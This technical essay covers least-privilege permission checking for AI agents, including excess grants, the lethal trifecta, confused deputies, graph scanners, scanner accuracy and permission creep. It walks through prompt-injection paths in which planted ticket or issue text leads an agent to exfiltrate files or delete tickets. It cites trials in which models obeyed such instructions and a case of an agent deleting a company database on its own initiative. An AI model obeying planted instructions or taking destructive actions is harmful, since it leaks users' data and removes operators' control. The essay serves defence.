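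The plans averaged 4.1 tools from catalogues of 11 to 28, and in 84.9% of the harmless runs they included every tool the agent used. Shavit concludes that at least 15% of tasks need a tool that the plan omits. That may overstate the problem, because the agent might not have needed every tool it used in a recorded run. In a simpler AgentDojo defence, a model picks the relevant tools and the agent runs with only those. Attacks succeeded 6.5% of the time. Agents completed 69.7% of harmless tasks, compared with 67.1% when they had every tool, so they apparently managed without the tools that the model left out.

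All the audit's figures come from replaying the runs of a 2024 model. In a small live trial with a newer model, none of 20 attacks succeeded even without a defence, so the trial couldn't show what the audit adds. The protection figures therefore apply to agents that are easy to mislead. Predicting which tools a task needs is hard with or without attacks, though a newer agent might choose its tools differently.

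The audit runs while the agent is working, but an owner could sometimes make the plan before deployment. The ticket agent receives the same request every day, so a model could draft its plan once and a person could correct it. The corrected plan would be a written estimate of R that a static checker could compare with the nine grants.

### What a reviewer adds

The owner has to decide part of R. For example, no analysis of code or text can settle whether the ticket agent should be allowed to reply to customers. A reviewer may also know about rare needs, such as a quarterly report that goes to a different channel.

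People can apply a fixed vocabulary fairly consistently. When Pan and colleagues wrote their reference manifests, agreement between the two authors was 0.91 on a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect. But they were deciding what a skill's instructions require, which is easier than deciding what a particular company's agent needs.

Review is also slow, and many people don't do it. Two of AgentBound's researchers each took eight hours to write policies for 24 servers, or about 20 minutes per server. Most of the developers who received a finished draft didn't answer. A reviewer under pressure may accept the access a vendor recommends, as happens when administrators authorise a connector with their own accounts. Others, like Crane, may know what a credential is for but not what it allows.

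The most practical approach is probably to have software draft the list of permissions the agent needs and a person justify each one. If the reviewer can't name a request that needs a permission, the owner should remove it and see whether anything breaks. The draft should draw on more than one source, so that the reviewer can question any permission that appears in the code but not in the job description.

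### Can a fixed grant be minimal?

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports an argument that fixed permissions tied to an identity suit agents poorly. To see why, let G be the permissions an agent is always granted, and let R(p) be the permissions that request p needs. The agent can serve all its requests only if G contains every R(p). During request p, its excess permissions are G \ R(p), which include everything that only the other requests need. This excess is empty for every request only if all requests need the same permissions.

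Suppose the ticket agent's owner also asks it to merge duplicate tickets once a week. The agent needs permission to read tickets and post to one chat channel for the summary, and to read and write tickets for the merge. The smallest fixed grant that supports both jobs includes all three permissions, so the agent can write to tickets while it summarises them and post to the channel while it merges them.

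In the SkillScope study, Wu and colleagues removed every action that had been excessive for some request, even if other requests needed it. Only 144 of 249 legitimate tasks (58%) still worked. When they restored the actions with conditions, such as "send the report only if the user asks for that", all 249 tasks worked, and the number of excessive actions across the tests fell by 89%. However, many of these conditions rely on the agent's model following written instructions, so they are weaker than having a service refuse the permission.

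Despite this argument, a checker can still test a configuration against a minimal grant when the agent's jobs are known. The ticket agent's three permissions are minimal for its two jobs together, since removing any of them would stop one job. A general-purpose agent is harder to check because its owner can't list the requests in advance. Almost any permission might be useful for some future request, so a checker has no basis for calling it excessive.

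Owners can avoid much of this trouble by giving agents narrower jobs. The more closely an agent resembles a conventional program, the more a checker can learn from its code and settings about what it needs. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of how developers handle risks in agent products, eight of the 35 participants limited which tools their agents could use or how the agents could use them. One had replaced a flexible agent with a "predefined workflow".

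Separate profiles offer a similar benefit without dropping any of the agent's tasks. The owner could create one profile for summaries and another for merging, each with its own tokens and only the two permissions it needs. The separation works only if something other than the model, such as a schedule or a person, chooses the profile. If the model can switch profiles itself, an attacker who misleads it can reach all three permissions again.

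Short-lived grants give the agent a permission only for the request that needs it. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) presents PAuth, which works out the permitted operations from the user's request and blocks everything else. If the request leaves out a necessary detail, such as an amount that appears only in an invoice, PAuth blocks the operation until the agent or the user settles it. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) discusses tokens that let an agent act for a user without exceeding the user's own rights. Such a token doesn't limit the agent to the task, because a user who is an administrator can do far more than any one request requires.

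With these approaches, someone has to define the profiles or the rules for issuing grants, and a mistake can stop legitimate work or create a new security gap. *Authorization Architectures* notes that a manipulated prompt may lead to a request for broader access than the user intended, and recommends measuring wrongly refused calls, delays and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks.

An agent that relies on short-lived grants may hold almost no permissions when it starts, so a scan of its tokens before deployment would find little. The reviewer needs to read the rule that issues the grants and list every permission it could allow, because that list is the agent's real granted set.

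## Which combinations of permissions are dangerous?

The number of excess permissions is a poor guide to how much harm an agent could do. An agent with twenty unneeded permissions to read public documentation is safer than one with a single unneeded permission to delete a database. Removing either the ticket agent's access to chat history or its shell would reduce its excess permissions from seven to six, but only removing the shell would stop it from running arbitrary commands. Counting also ignores combinations. Two permissions may be harmless separately but dangerous together, and the job may need both, so an agent with no excess permissions can still be unsafe.

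### Ranking single grants

A more useful way to rank permissions is by what they can reach, whether anyone could undo the damage, and who can influence how the agent uses them. Strangers write support tickets, so they may influence every tool available to an agent that reads those tickets. They have less influence over a tool whose code sets some of the inputs. For example, if a tool can post to only one channel, a stranger might affect the message but not who receives it.

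One reasonable order for the seven excess grants, assuming that the shell can read the ticketing token, is:

| Excess grant | What it can reach | Can the owner undo the damage? |
|---|---|---|
| Run shell commands | Everything the operating-system account can use, including the token | Often not |
| Write to the home directory | Personal files, and login scripts that run commands later | Files, if there is a backup |
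| Delete tickets | Every ticket | Only if the service keeps copies |
| Read the home directory | Private files, perhaps including keys | Keys are replaceable, but other leaked secrets stay leaked |
| Post elsewhere in chat | Every channel open to the account | Not once people have read the message |
| Write to tickets | Every ticket | Usually, from the ticket's history |
| Read chat history | Internal conversations | Not after a leak |

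The ranking depends on the company. A company that keeps no backups of its tickets might rank deletion first. But any permission to change permissions belongs near the top.

### The confused deputy

An attacker needs no permissions if they can influence a program that has them. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, after Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because it had permission to write there.

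The compiler had excess permissions, since it needed to write only one file in the directory but could write them all. But Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, its own permission and the user's. The compiler could not specify which one it was using for each file. Engineers added a way to switch between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy proposed capabilities, references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give.

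The ticket agent is in a similar position because it uses its owner's tokens while reading strangers' text. It may be even easier to confuse because, as Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, language models cannot reliably judge an instruction's importance by where it came from. The nearest equivalent of a capability is a narrow tool, such as one that posts only to the summary channel and takes no channel name. A static checker can look for broad tools that let the model supply any file path, web address or recipient.

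Hardy also points out that the code for debugging output was correct until engineers gave the compiler permission to write in its own directory. A reviewer who approves a new permission should therefore recheck the tools the agent already has.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can follow instructions that an attacker has planted in the content and send the attacker private data. A single MCP server may provide all three. GitHub's official server could read private code and public issues, which anyone can write, and could publish what it found in a pull request.

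Suppose nobody outside the ticket agent's company can read its chat or see the agent's changes to tickets. An attacker could still submit a ticket with instructions to read a private file and use the shell to send it to the attacker's website. The owner can't remove the untrusted content or all the private data, because the agent's job is to read tickets, and they contain customers' details. The shell is the agent's only direct way to send data out, so removing it would block this attack. The owner should also remove write access to the home directory, since an attacker could get the agent to add a command to a login script that sends data out the next time someone logs in.

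If customers can see updates to their tickets, the ticket-update tool can also leak private data. An attacker could file a ticket and have the agent paste the data into it. The simple scanner described earlier rated this tool low-risk. Even the two grants the job needs may allow a leak, because Willison counts links as outbound channels. An attacker could trick the agent into posting a link with a customer's details in its URL, and those details would leak when a colleague clicked it.

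The trifecta covers only data theft. A planted ticket that made the agent delete every other ticket would steal nothing. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case too. Under the rule, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change things or communicate externally

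In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the addition of the ability to change things as a risk factor, but later objected that combining it with untrusted input can be harmful even without access to private data. For example, an agent that reads web pages and posts publicly could spread an attacker's message.

Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and warns that it doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes. By Crane's account, the agent that deleted PocketOS's database acted on its own initiative, not on an attacker's instructions, so keeping untrusted text away from it would not have prevented the deletion.

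### Finding paths in a graph

An agent can use its tools in any combination, and Invariant Labs (2025), a security research group, argues that a reviewer must consider them all. Seven tools have 128 possible combinations, and thirty have more than a billion. A scanner can avoid listing them by building a graph. It makes each tool, data store and credential a node and draws an arrow wherever information or authority can pass between them. It then labels the nodes that supply untrusted text, hold private data or lead outside, and searches for paths that join them. The ticket agent has at least two dangerous paths:

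- stranger's ticket → ticket search → model → read file → model → shell → internet
- stranger's ticket → ticket search → model → shell → ticketing token → delete tickets

The deletion path appears only if the credential has its own node, because none of the agent's tools is for deleting tickets.

For one agent in one session, searching the graph for paths adds little, because the model can pass almost any tool's output to any other tool. The scanner could instead check whether the agent has all three parts of the trifecta. The graph becomes more useful when something limits the flow of data between tools, such as an approval step or a division between agents.

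*AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) builds such graphs from the source code of agents written with any of five common frameworks. In one example, a research agent can search the web and hand work to a second agent, which can send email only with approval. AgentFlow draws the handoff as an arrow and puts the approval rule between the second agent and the email tool. Because handoffs depend on the model, AgentFlow draws every arrow the code allows, including some the agent may never follow.

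AgentFlow searched 5,399 public programs for paths along which a prompt could influence the inputs of a sensitive tool. It found 4,357 such paths in 238 programs (4.4%), and the most common danger was sending data outside. The search didn't require the agent to have access to private data, so the 4.4% isn't an estimate of the share of programs with the lethal trifecta.

### Shells and raw database queries

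A shell can supply the whole trifecta by itself, because it can download a web page, read private files and send them to another computer. In the graph, the shell needs arrows to every file, credential and network address that its operating-system account can reach. If the ticket agent kept its shell, removing its file-reading tool would make the configuration look safer without protecting any files.

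A tool that runs any database query can read, change or delete anything the database login allows, while a narrower tool might only look up one order by its number.

These tools also let one approval cover many kinds of action. A user who approves all shell commands in advance to avoid constant prompts also approves any command that sends a message or deletes a file.

### Skills that are dangerous together

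Skills by different authors can be dangerous in combination even if each has a legitimate purpose. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a backup skill that copies login keys into a shared folder. A debugging skill uploads recent files from the same folder to a public website, because its author assumed the folder would contain only diagnostic files. To expose the keys, a malicious web page would only have to get the agent to run the backup skill and then the debugging skill.

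Their scanner represents each skill as a node in a graph. It draws an arrow between two skills when one writes a file or environment variable that the other reads, or when one calls the other by name. It also looks for handoffs through the conversation, such as one skill listing targets and another acting on them. The scanner then uses seven rules to search the graph for patterns such as a path from a skill that reads sensitive data to one that sends data out. A language model can propose missing arrows, and a final model check rejects any finding without supporting evidence in the files.

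The accuracy figures come from synthetic cases in SCR-Bench, a benchmark introduced in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026). The benchmark contains skills that are harmless alone but can cause harm together. In some cases, one skill finds a target and another acts on it. In others, a security-review skill makes a harmful installation look trustworthy, or earlier text makes an action seem already approved.

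Gandhi and colleagues adapted these cases into 668 risky sets of skills and added 657 harmless ones. Their scanner found 665 of the risky sets and raised nine false alarms, for a recall of 99.6% and a precision of 98.7%. A language model that read the same files without a graph found 657 but raised 362 false alarms. The scanner relies heavily on its own model. In a separate test on part of the benchmark, its fixed rules alone found only 146 of 267 risky sets, though they raised no false alarms.

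There is much less evidence from real skills. Among 1,587 skills from 75 popular GitHub repositories, the researchers confirmed two dangerous combinations. One pairs a skill that retrieves old conversations with one that posts to Slack. In their test, the retrieval skill brought back an attacker's instruction hidden in a GitHub issue from an earlier session. GPT-5.2-Codex followed the instruction in two of 12 runs and GLM-5 in seven. The other combination leaked a test login token in five of 12 runs with GPT-5.2-Codex and six with GLM-5.

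The scanner flagged two combinations among the roughly 1.26 million pairs that 1,587 skills can form. It required evidence of a specific link between skills, and nobody measured how many real combinations it missed, so the low count doesn't prove that dangerous pairs are rare. A simple trifecta check would flag many more, since it would count any skill that reads private data alongside any that sends messages, provided the agent also reads untrusted text.

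### Permissions spread over several agents

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, extends the analysis to groups of agents. The method arranges a company's resources in a tree of divisions, departments and teams, and defines the distance between two actions, a and b, on different resources as:

d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest branch that contains both resources, with the whole company at depth 0. F rises from 1 to 2 with the resources' sensitivity. In Parisel's example, F is 1.75 for the most important pairs. Two resources in different finance teams share a branch at depth 2, so the distance between them is 1.75/32, or about 0.05. A finance resource and an engineering resource share a branch only at depth 1, so the distance between them is 1.75/8, or about 0.22.

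The graph has an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages. In either case, the largest distance between their relevant actions must also reach a threshold set by the company. An agent's "effective autonomy" includes its own actions and those of every agent it can reach by following the arrows. The method flags, among other things, an agent that can influence whoever approves its requests. In the example, one agent writes the evidence that a second agent reads before deciding whether to release something to the first. Both agents stay within their individual limits, so the problem can be found only by analyzing them together.

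The only evidence is this worked example, which has ten agents in an invented company. Parisel set the threshold at exactly the distance between finance and engineering, so the example illustrates the rules but can't show how often their warnings would be right. The distance also doesn't account for what an action does. Reading a record and deleting it have a distance of zero because they concern the same resource. A reviewer would still need to consider whether each action is reversible. Parisel treats a warning as a reason for review, not as proof of danger.

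### When the job needs all three parts

Many useful agents need the whole trifecta. An email assistant, for example, has to read strangers' messages, search a private inbox and send replies. Filtering out malicious text is unreliable. Willison describes a 2025 study in which researchers bypassed 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. For jobs that need all three properties, Meta recommends human approval or another reliable check. Developers can also limit where the agent sends data or divide the work between agents.

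Restricting destinations suits the ticket agent, which posts to one known channel. A static check can confirm that the tool's code fixes the channel, that network rules block other addresses, and that no shell can bypass either limit. The check can't show that every permitted destination is safe. If the rules allow a public code-hosting site, an attacker could receive stolen data in their own project there. Willison (2026) also endorses keeping home directories and cloud credentials away from the agent, which limits what it could leak.

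Separating agents works only if an attacker's instructions can't pass between them. If one agent reads tickets and another posts the summary, the summary might contain a planted instruction. A static check can confirm that the agents have separate tokens and share no files or memory. It can also confirm that the first agent passes on only a number and a category from a fixed list, which leaves almost no room for an instruction. If the first agent passes on free text, the check can't rule out a planted instruction.

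A static check can confirm that the host requires approval for a particular tool and that no other tool lets the agent bypass it. In Gandhi and colleagues' test, the Slack skill sent messages through the shell, which the user had approved in advance. The researchers replaced the skill with one that uses a separate MCP tool, so the user could require approval for messages without having to approve every shell command. A written instruction to "ask first" is weaker, because a prompt injection may cause the agent to ignore it.

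The researchers' recommended changes, which also included safer code and instructions, stopped the test attacks in every trial for 47 of 55 findings. But the testers always withheld approval for the harmful step. A busy user might approve it without reading the request, and inspecting the configuration can't show how carefully the user will read.

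## How often are static findings right, and what do they miss?

A scanner can fail by raising false alarms or by missing dangerous grants. With TP for correct findings, FP for false alarms and FN for missed problems:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision also depends on how common the problem is. Suppose a company's agents have 1,000 grants, of which 50 are dangerous. A scanner with 95% recall finds 47.5 of them on average. If it also flags 5% of the 950 harmless grants, it raises 47.5 false alarms, so its precision is only 50%. The same scanner would have a very different precision on other collections:

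| Dangerous grants in 1,000 | Correct findings | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| 50 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |

In general, if a share b of the grants is dangerous, recall is r, and the scanner flags a share f of the harmless grants:

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

Researchers often test scanners on collections in which about half the cases are bad, so precision should usually be lower on ordinary configurations, where bad cases are rarer. It may not drop if the scanner also wrongly flags a smaller share of the harmless configurations. SkillScope wrongly flagged six of 100 harmless skills in its test. At that rate, it would have raised about 3,700 false alarms on the 68,312 public skills, more than half of its 6,590 reports. But the researchers' manual check found only about 6% of the reports wrong, which implies that SkillScope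 flagged fewer than 1% of the harmless public skills. The harmless skills in the test were presumably harder to judge than most.

Recall determines how much an owner learns from a clean result. In the 1,000-grant example, the scanner leaves 905 grants unflagged, of which 2.5 (0.3%) are dangerous. With a recall of 22%, about 940 grants would be unflagged and 39 of them (4%) would be dangerous, which is only slightly below the 5% before the scan.

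*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared the three scanners on the ClawHub skill catalogue with the judgement of two human reviewers on 180 skills. The scanners' recall ranged from 22% to 61%. These figures don't measure permission checking directly, because the reviewers flagged any concern that deserved a person's attention, not only excessive permissions.

### How much a small benchmark can show

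Agent Audit's recall of 95% comes from finding 40 of 42 known problems, and with so few problems luck matters. A Wilson interval estimates how much. If a scanner finds k of n problems, let p = k/n and, for 95% confidence, z = 1.96. The interval is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The interval for 40 out of 42 is 84% to 99%. Agent Audit's precision, 40 correct findings out of 46, has an interval of 74% to 94%. For its MCP configuration rules, with about nine correct findings out of 15, the interval is 36% to 80%.

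The real uncertainty is larger because the formula assumes that the 42 problems are a random sample of those the scanner will meet in use, when in fact the researchers chose them. *AgentLens* (2026) reports a test of Agent Audit on two real projects. In Langflow, a program for building agents, Agent Audit found none of the vulnerabilities that the *AgentLens* researchers confirmed by running the software, while their own tool found 11. In the coding agent Aider, Agent Audit found three and their tool found eight, and many of Agent Audit's other findings were false alarms. The *AgentLens* researchers had an interest in their own tool, and most of these vulnerabilities may have had nothing to do with permissions. Still, finding none of at least 11 problems is hard to reconcile with a recall of 84% or more.

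Results also depend on whether developers designed the scanner for the kind of problem being tested. The static scanner in *SkillAudit* (2026) found 91% of 186 problems that experts had planted in 29 skills. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), established code scanners, whose rules mostly target conventional software, found only 14–25% of the problems in a benchmark of agent software.

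### Which findings hold up

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, searched the code of 14,353 MCP servers for 31 text patterns, then checked 294 of the findings by hand, 42 of each kind:

| Finding | Correct, out of 42 | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Software package without a fixed version | 39 | 93% |
| Caller's token passed on to another service | 33 | 79% |
| Server open to the network without authentication | 30 | 71% |
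| Unchecked requests to outside addresses | 30 | 71% |
| Insecure handling of secrets | 16 | 38% |
| Over-broad scope | 10 | 24% |
| Command injection | 7 | 17% |

The scanner's findings were most often right when the matched text was itself the problem, as with a package that has no fixed version. Whether a scope is too broad depends on how the server uses it, which a text pattern can't show. Findings of over-broad scopes matter most for permission checking, and three-quarters of them were wrong. Correcting for these errors reduces the share of servers with an over-broad scope from 0.88% to 0.21%. One person did all the labelling and counted undecidable cases as false alarms, so the true precision may be somewhat higher.

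Overall, 56% of the checked findings were correct. But the sample had equal numbers of each kind of finding, and the more reliable kinds affected more servers. Weighting each kind by the number of servers it affected gives about 68%.

Kraishan also inspected 120 files that the scanner had not flagged and found real problems in two. There were at least 244,000 such files, so if the 120 are typical, about 4,000 of the unflagged files contain a problem, compared with roughly 3,000 correct findings. The scanner could easily have missed more than it found, but the estimate rests on only two cases, and its 95% interval runs from about 1,200 files to 14,000.

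Legitimate use of credentials is a particularly common cause of false alarms. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) reports that 11 skills in a research library had at least one critical finding. Eight of them fit a pattern that the library's maintainers had already identified as harmless, in which a skill reads its own API key and uses it to call its own service. Kapner and colleagues found similar false alarms with a graph rule that looked for stolen credentials. Of the six repositories it flagged, five used a key with the service that had issued it, and the sixth merely counted tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes. A scanner should therefore check whether a key is being sent to the service that issued it before reporting a theft.

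### Broad approvals in 2,660 coding-agent setups

The main results of Kapner and colleagues concern configurations rather than server code. In September 2026 they scanned 3,171 public GitHub repositories. Of these, 511 were skill collections and 2,660 were setups, which combine at least two kinds of component, such as skills, MCP settings and permission settings. The scanner had 31 candidate rules. The researchers based their main results on the six that produced at least 50 findings a second program could check, with near-complete agreement between the two programs and few findings rejected on review. Three of these rules concern security:

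| Finding | Setups | Share of all setups | Share of setups with the relevant component |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP package without a fixed version | 260 | 9.8% | 24.5% |
| Skill that pre-approves broad tool use | 101 | 3.8% | 5.1% |
| Settings that pre-approve broad command execution | 67 | 2.5% | 12.6% |
| At least one of these | 409 | 15.4% | – |

Including the other three rules, which look for missing descriptions and headers, raises the total to 475 setups, or 17.9%. Among the skill collections, 19 (3.7%) had a skill with broad pre-approval, and 35 (6.8%) broke at least one of the six rules. By definition, collections contain no MCP or permission settings, so the lower totals don't mean their authors are more careful.

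The 15.4% doesn't estimate over-privilege, because an unpinned package grants no permission, although an update could change the code that runs with the agent's permissions. Only 165 setups (6.2%) had a broad pre-approval in their settings or skills. Some of those agents may need it, but the researchers had no record of what the agents were for. They also didn't measure recall, and their search favoured repositories that advertise agent tools, so private company configurations may be quite different.

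A correction involving the file-search program `find` raises a concern about how researchers validate scanners. The scanner had treated broad approval of `find` as permission to run any program, but according to Claude Code's documentation, it doesn't grant that permission. Removing the 62 mistaken findings reduced the number of setups flagged by the six rules from 503 to 488, and a review of disputed findings then reduced it to 475.

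The second program had confirmed 8,435 of the 8,547 findings it could judge, or 98.7%. These included the mistaken `find` findings, because the same team had written both programs. The researchers estimated that rejecting all the disputed findings would give 474 setups and accepting them all would give 488, a difference of 14. The error that both programs missed changed the count by 15.

Human review can have the same weakness. One of the researchers reviewed the findings and agreed with 93% of the recorded labels, but with only 71% of those decided by a language model. Even perfect agreement would not have ruled out the `find` error, because the reviewer could have shared the misunderstanding behind it.

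A better check is to put the entry in a test configuration, run the host, and see whether it prompts for approval before `find` starts another program. The researchers recommend test cases for each version of a host, because its behaviour can change. In version 2.1.257, for example, Claude Code began ignoring a project setting that turned off permission prompts, so a correct scanner rule for that setting could have become wrong with the update.

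Disagreement between scanners is also hard to interpret, partly because they are designed to detect different things. The three ClawHub scanners disagreed on 23,702 of 61,990 skills, or 38%. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) found that no two of the scanners it studied agreed on more than 10.4% of the skills that either had flagged. VirusTotal, a service that combines many malware scanners, flagged 73% of the skills the catalogue classed as malicious. SkillSpector, which uses a language model, flagged 7% of those but 75% of the skills classed as suspicious. A majority vote could therefore discard a correct warning that only one scanner was designed to give.

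### Code and settings that a scanner can't see

A static tool can miss code even when it has the whole program. Samhi, Just and colleagues (2024), in *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis*, ran 13 tools on 1,000 Android apps. They then gave each app random input for five minutes and recorded which methods ran. They counted a method as missed if it ran but was absent from the tool's call graph.

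On average, the tools missed 61% of the methods that ran. The paper reports in one place that the best tools missed 40%, but elsewhere it gives a recall of up to 67%, which means they missed only a third. These comparisons use the 126 apps that every tool could process, which were probably among the simplest. The test runs covered only about 8% of an average app's methods, so the tools may have missed much more in the code that never ran.

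The main cause of missed methods was calls from outside the app's own code. When a user taps a button, for example, Android calls the method that responds. The app never calls that method itself, so a tool that doesn't account for Android's call leaves out the method and everything that method calls. Methods missed indirectly, because the method that calls them was left out, made up about four-fifths of the total. Libraries and app-building frameworks caused many of the gaps, and tools can't analyse code that an app downloads while running.

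Reducing false paths through the code made static analysis miss more of the real ones. One tool, FlowDroid, missed an average of 1,294 methods per app with its least precise call-graph algorithm and 1,965 with its most precise.

MCP servers can cause the same problem, because a framework calls the functions that developers mark as tools. A scanner that doesn't recognise the framework's marker may treat a tool as code that never runs. A scan for dangerous operations will then miss those inside the tool, and a check for unused permissions will wrongly flag permissions that the tool uses.

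Even a tool's full code may not show what the tool will do. If a tool writes to whatever file path the model supplies, the path isn't chosen until the agent runs, so a static checker has to assume that the tool could write anywhere. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested three situations, each with a wanted and an unwanted action. A checker that relied on static analysis alone blocked all three unwanted actions, but it also blocked one wanted action because it couldn't determine where the tool would write. With run-time checks added inside the tools, the system got all six right. Six cases are too few to estimate error rates, but they illustrate why a cautious static checker blocks legitimate work.

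The researchers modified a file-writing tool to send usage statistics over the network, and the static analysis found the connection, which the tool's description had left out. Their prototype analyzes Rust code, and Rust's strict rules make this easier. Many tools are written in Python or JavaScript, where reliable analysis is much harder and would probably reject more legitimate calls.

The analysis also stops where a tool passes work to a shell, a database or a web service. A reviewer may have no code for a remote or proprietary tool. Kraishan could not obtain code for a third of the 21,643 servers in the public registry, and rightly excluded them instead of counting them as clean. The agent's files also don't show settings held by a provider, such as the permissions of PocketOS's token.

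Some skill scanners also miss problems because they use a quick static filter to label some skills safe and have a language model examine only the rest. Gandhi and colleagues tested two such scanners on 556 cases and found that the filters had labeled safe more than 97% of the problems the scanners missed.

### Which warnings developers act on

A correct warning achieves nothing if the developer ignores it, so *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) counts a finding as an "effective false positive" if developers take no positive action after seeing it, even if it is correct. In one example, developers kept reporting that a correct warning was wrong because they had misunderstood a function. The reports stopped after the team rewrote the message to explain what the function accepted.

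Google first ran a tool called FindBugs every night and put its findings on a dashboard, which few developers visited. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week on the findings. They reviewed 3,954 warnings and filed bug reports for 1,746 of them (44%), but fixed only 640 (16%). Many of the warnings were correct but not important enough to fix.

*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) describes a more direct comparison. Facebook first ran its Infer tool on its Android code overnight and assigned 20 to 30 of the reported problems to developers, who fixed almost none of them. The team then had Infer comment on each code change during review, and developers fixed more than 70% of the problems it reported, although the analysis and its false-positive rate were the same. This wasn't a randomised trial, and the comments concerned new problems while the nightly list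 included old ones, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

Facebook's developers explained that a warning about old code forces them to leave their current work and remember how the old code functions. It may also reach somebody who knows nothing about that code. During review, the author is already thinking about the change and usually knows why it is there. For an agent, the equivalent is to show a warning when someone adds a tool or requests a scope, while they can still explain why the agent needs it.

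### Blocking a deployment or issuing a warning

Google requires checks that stop a program from being built to produce no effective false positives, but allows comments during code review a rate of up to 10%. By those limits, no finding in Kraishan's sample was reliable enough to block a build, and only the unpinned packages would qualify for a comment. Kraishan is more lenient and would let unpinned packages and passed-on tokens block a change. For over-broad scopes and possible command injection, Kraishan would analyze how the code uses the values before showing anyone a warning.

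There is a reasonable case for leniency in security. Let p be a finding's precision, h the average harm from letting a dangerous grant through, and c the cost of wrongly blocking a deployment. Blocking is worthwhile when:

p × h > (1 − p) × c

If letting a real problem through does 20 times as much harm as a wrong block, blocking is worthwhile at any precision above about 5%, so even the over-broad scope rule, at 24%, would qualify. But that holds only if people keep taking the alarms seriously. At Google, false positives made developers lose confidence in FindBugs, and an owner who is used to wrong blocks may start approving exceptions without reading them.

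Facebook's security scanner, Zoncolan, comments directly on a code change only for its most reliable categories of finding. It sends less certain findings to the security engineer on duty, who can block the change, and leaves the rest on a list for later security reviews. Developers or security engineers acted on about 80% of its reports. By 2019, Distefano and colleagues knew of about 11 problems that it should have caught but missed, though they could count only those found another way.

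For agent permissions, the most reliable blocking rule compares the configuration with a decision a person has already made. If the ticket agent's owner has approved the two grants it needs, a scanner can block a third without judging whether it is dangerous. The team still has to test that the scanner reads each kind of configuration entry correctly. It should also fix existing violations before turning the rule on, as Google does with new build checks, so the rule doesn't stop work on agents nobody has changed.

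Without an approved list, a finding such as access to a whole home directory should usually go as a warning to someone who knows the agent's job. If the scanner reports a token's permissions as unknown and the token might reach production data, the deployment should wait until someone checks its permissions with the provider.

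## How do permissions grow after the first review?

An approved list of grants is right on the day a reviewer approves it, but agents and their tools keep changing. Permission creep is the growth of granted permissions over time without a matching growth in need. Four kinds of change can leave an agent with more than its job requires:

| Change | Example for the ticket agent | Effect | Visible in the agent's own files? |
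|---|---|---|---|
| Someone adds a grant | A developer approves the shell to fix a fault and leaves it approved | G grows | Yes for a tool grant, usually not for a token scope |
| A tool or server changes | The message tool starts to accept any channel name | C grows, and sometimes G | Only if the team keeps the tool's code with the agent |
| A provider widens a role | The ticketing service adds bulk export to an existing scope | G grows | No |
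| The job shrinks | The owner stops asking for duplicate tickets to be merged, but the token can still write | R shrinks | Only if the files include a job description |

Comparing this month's configuration files with last month's will reveal a new tool grant but may miss permissions that grew in other ways. For example, when AWS mistakenly widened one of its managed policies in 2021, its customers' files didn't change.

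### Two histories of phone apps

*Permission Evolution in the Android Ecosystem* (Wei, Gomez and colleagues, 2012) followed 237 popular apps through 1,703 versions, covering at least three years for each app. Developers added permissions 857 times and removed them 183 times. Changes to Android explained less than 2% of this, so nearly all the growth came from developers' choices.

The researchers then ran Stowaway, the checker from the 2011 Android study, on every version. Over time, 19.6% of the apps became over-privileged and 11.6% stopped being so, while 25.2% were over-privileged throughout. By these figures, the over-privileged share rose from about 37% to 45%.

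Part of that rise may be an error. Stowaway's permission map described Android 2.2. One of the permissions that newly over-privileged apps most often added was for near-field communication, which Android introduced in the next version. Unless the researchers updated the map, Stowaway would have reported that permission as unnecessary even in apps that used it. An agent scanner's map will also go out of date when a service adds new scopes.

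Taylor and Martinovic (2016), in *Quantifying Permission-Creep in the Google Play Store*, took seven snapshots of the store between October 2014 and June 2016, covering about 1.6 million apps, and counted the permissions that guard sensitive data. Between one snapshot and the next, 86% of apps had no update. Of the updated apps, an average of 13.2% added permissions each quarter and 7.9% removed some. About 25,000 apps added permissions each quarter, less than 2% of the store. Growth was fastest among apps with more than a million downloads, whose average rose from 5.1 permissions to 5.5 over the 20 months.

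Taylor and Martinovic didn't examine the apps' code, so they couldn't tell whether an app used its new permissions. They call such additions "not inherently bad", since an app that gains a photo feature needs the camera. Permissions that developers added and soon removed are better evidence of mistakes. This happened 7,574 times with the permission to write to the calendar, and it seems unlikely that so many developers added a calendar feature and dropped it within months.

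Users may not have noticed some of the growth, because once they had accepted one permission in a group, Android granted others in that group automatically.

### Agents with more power to act

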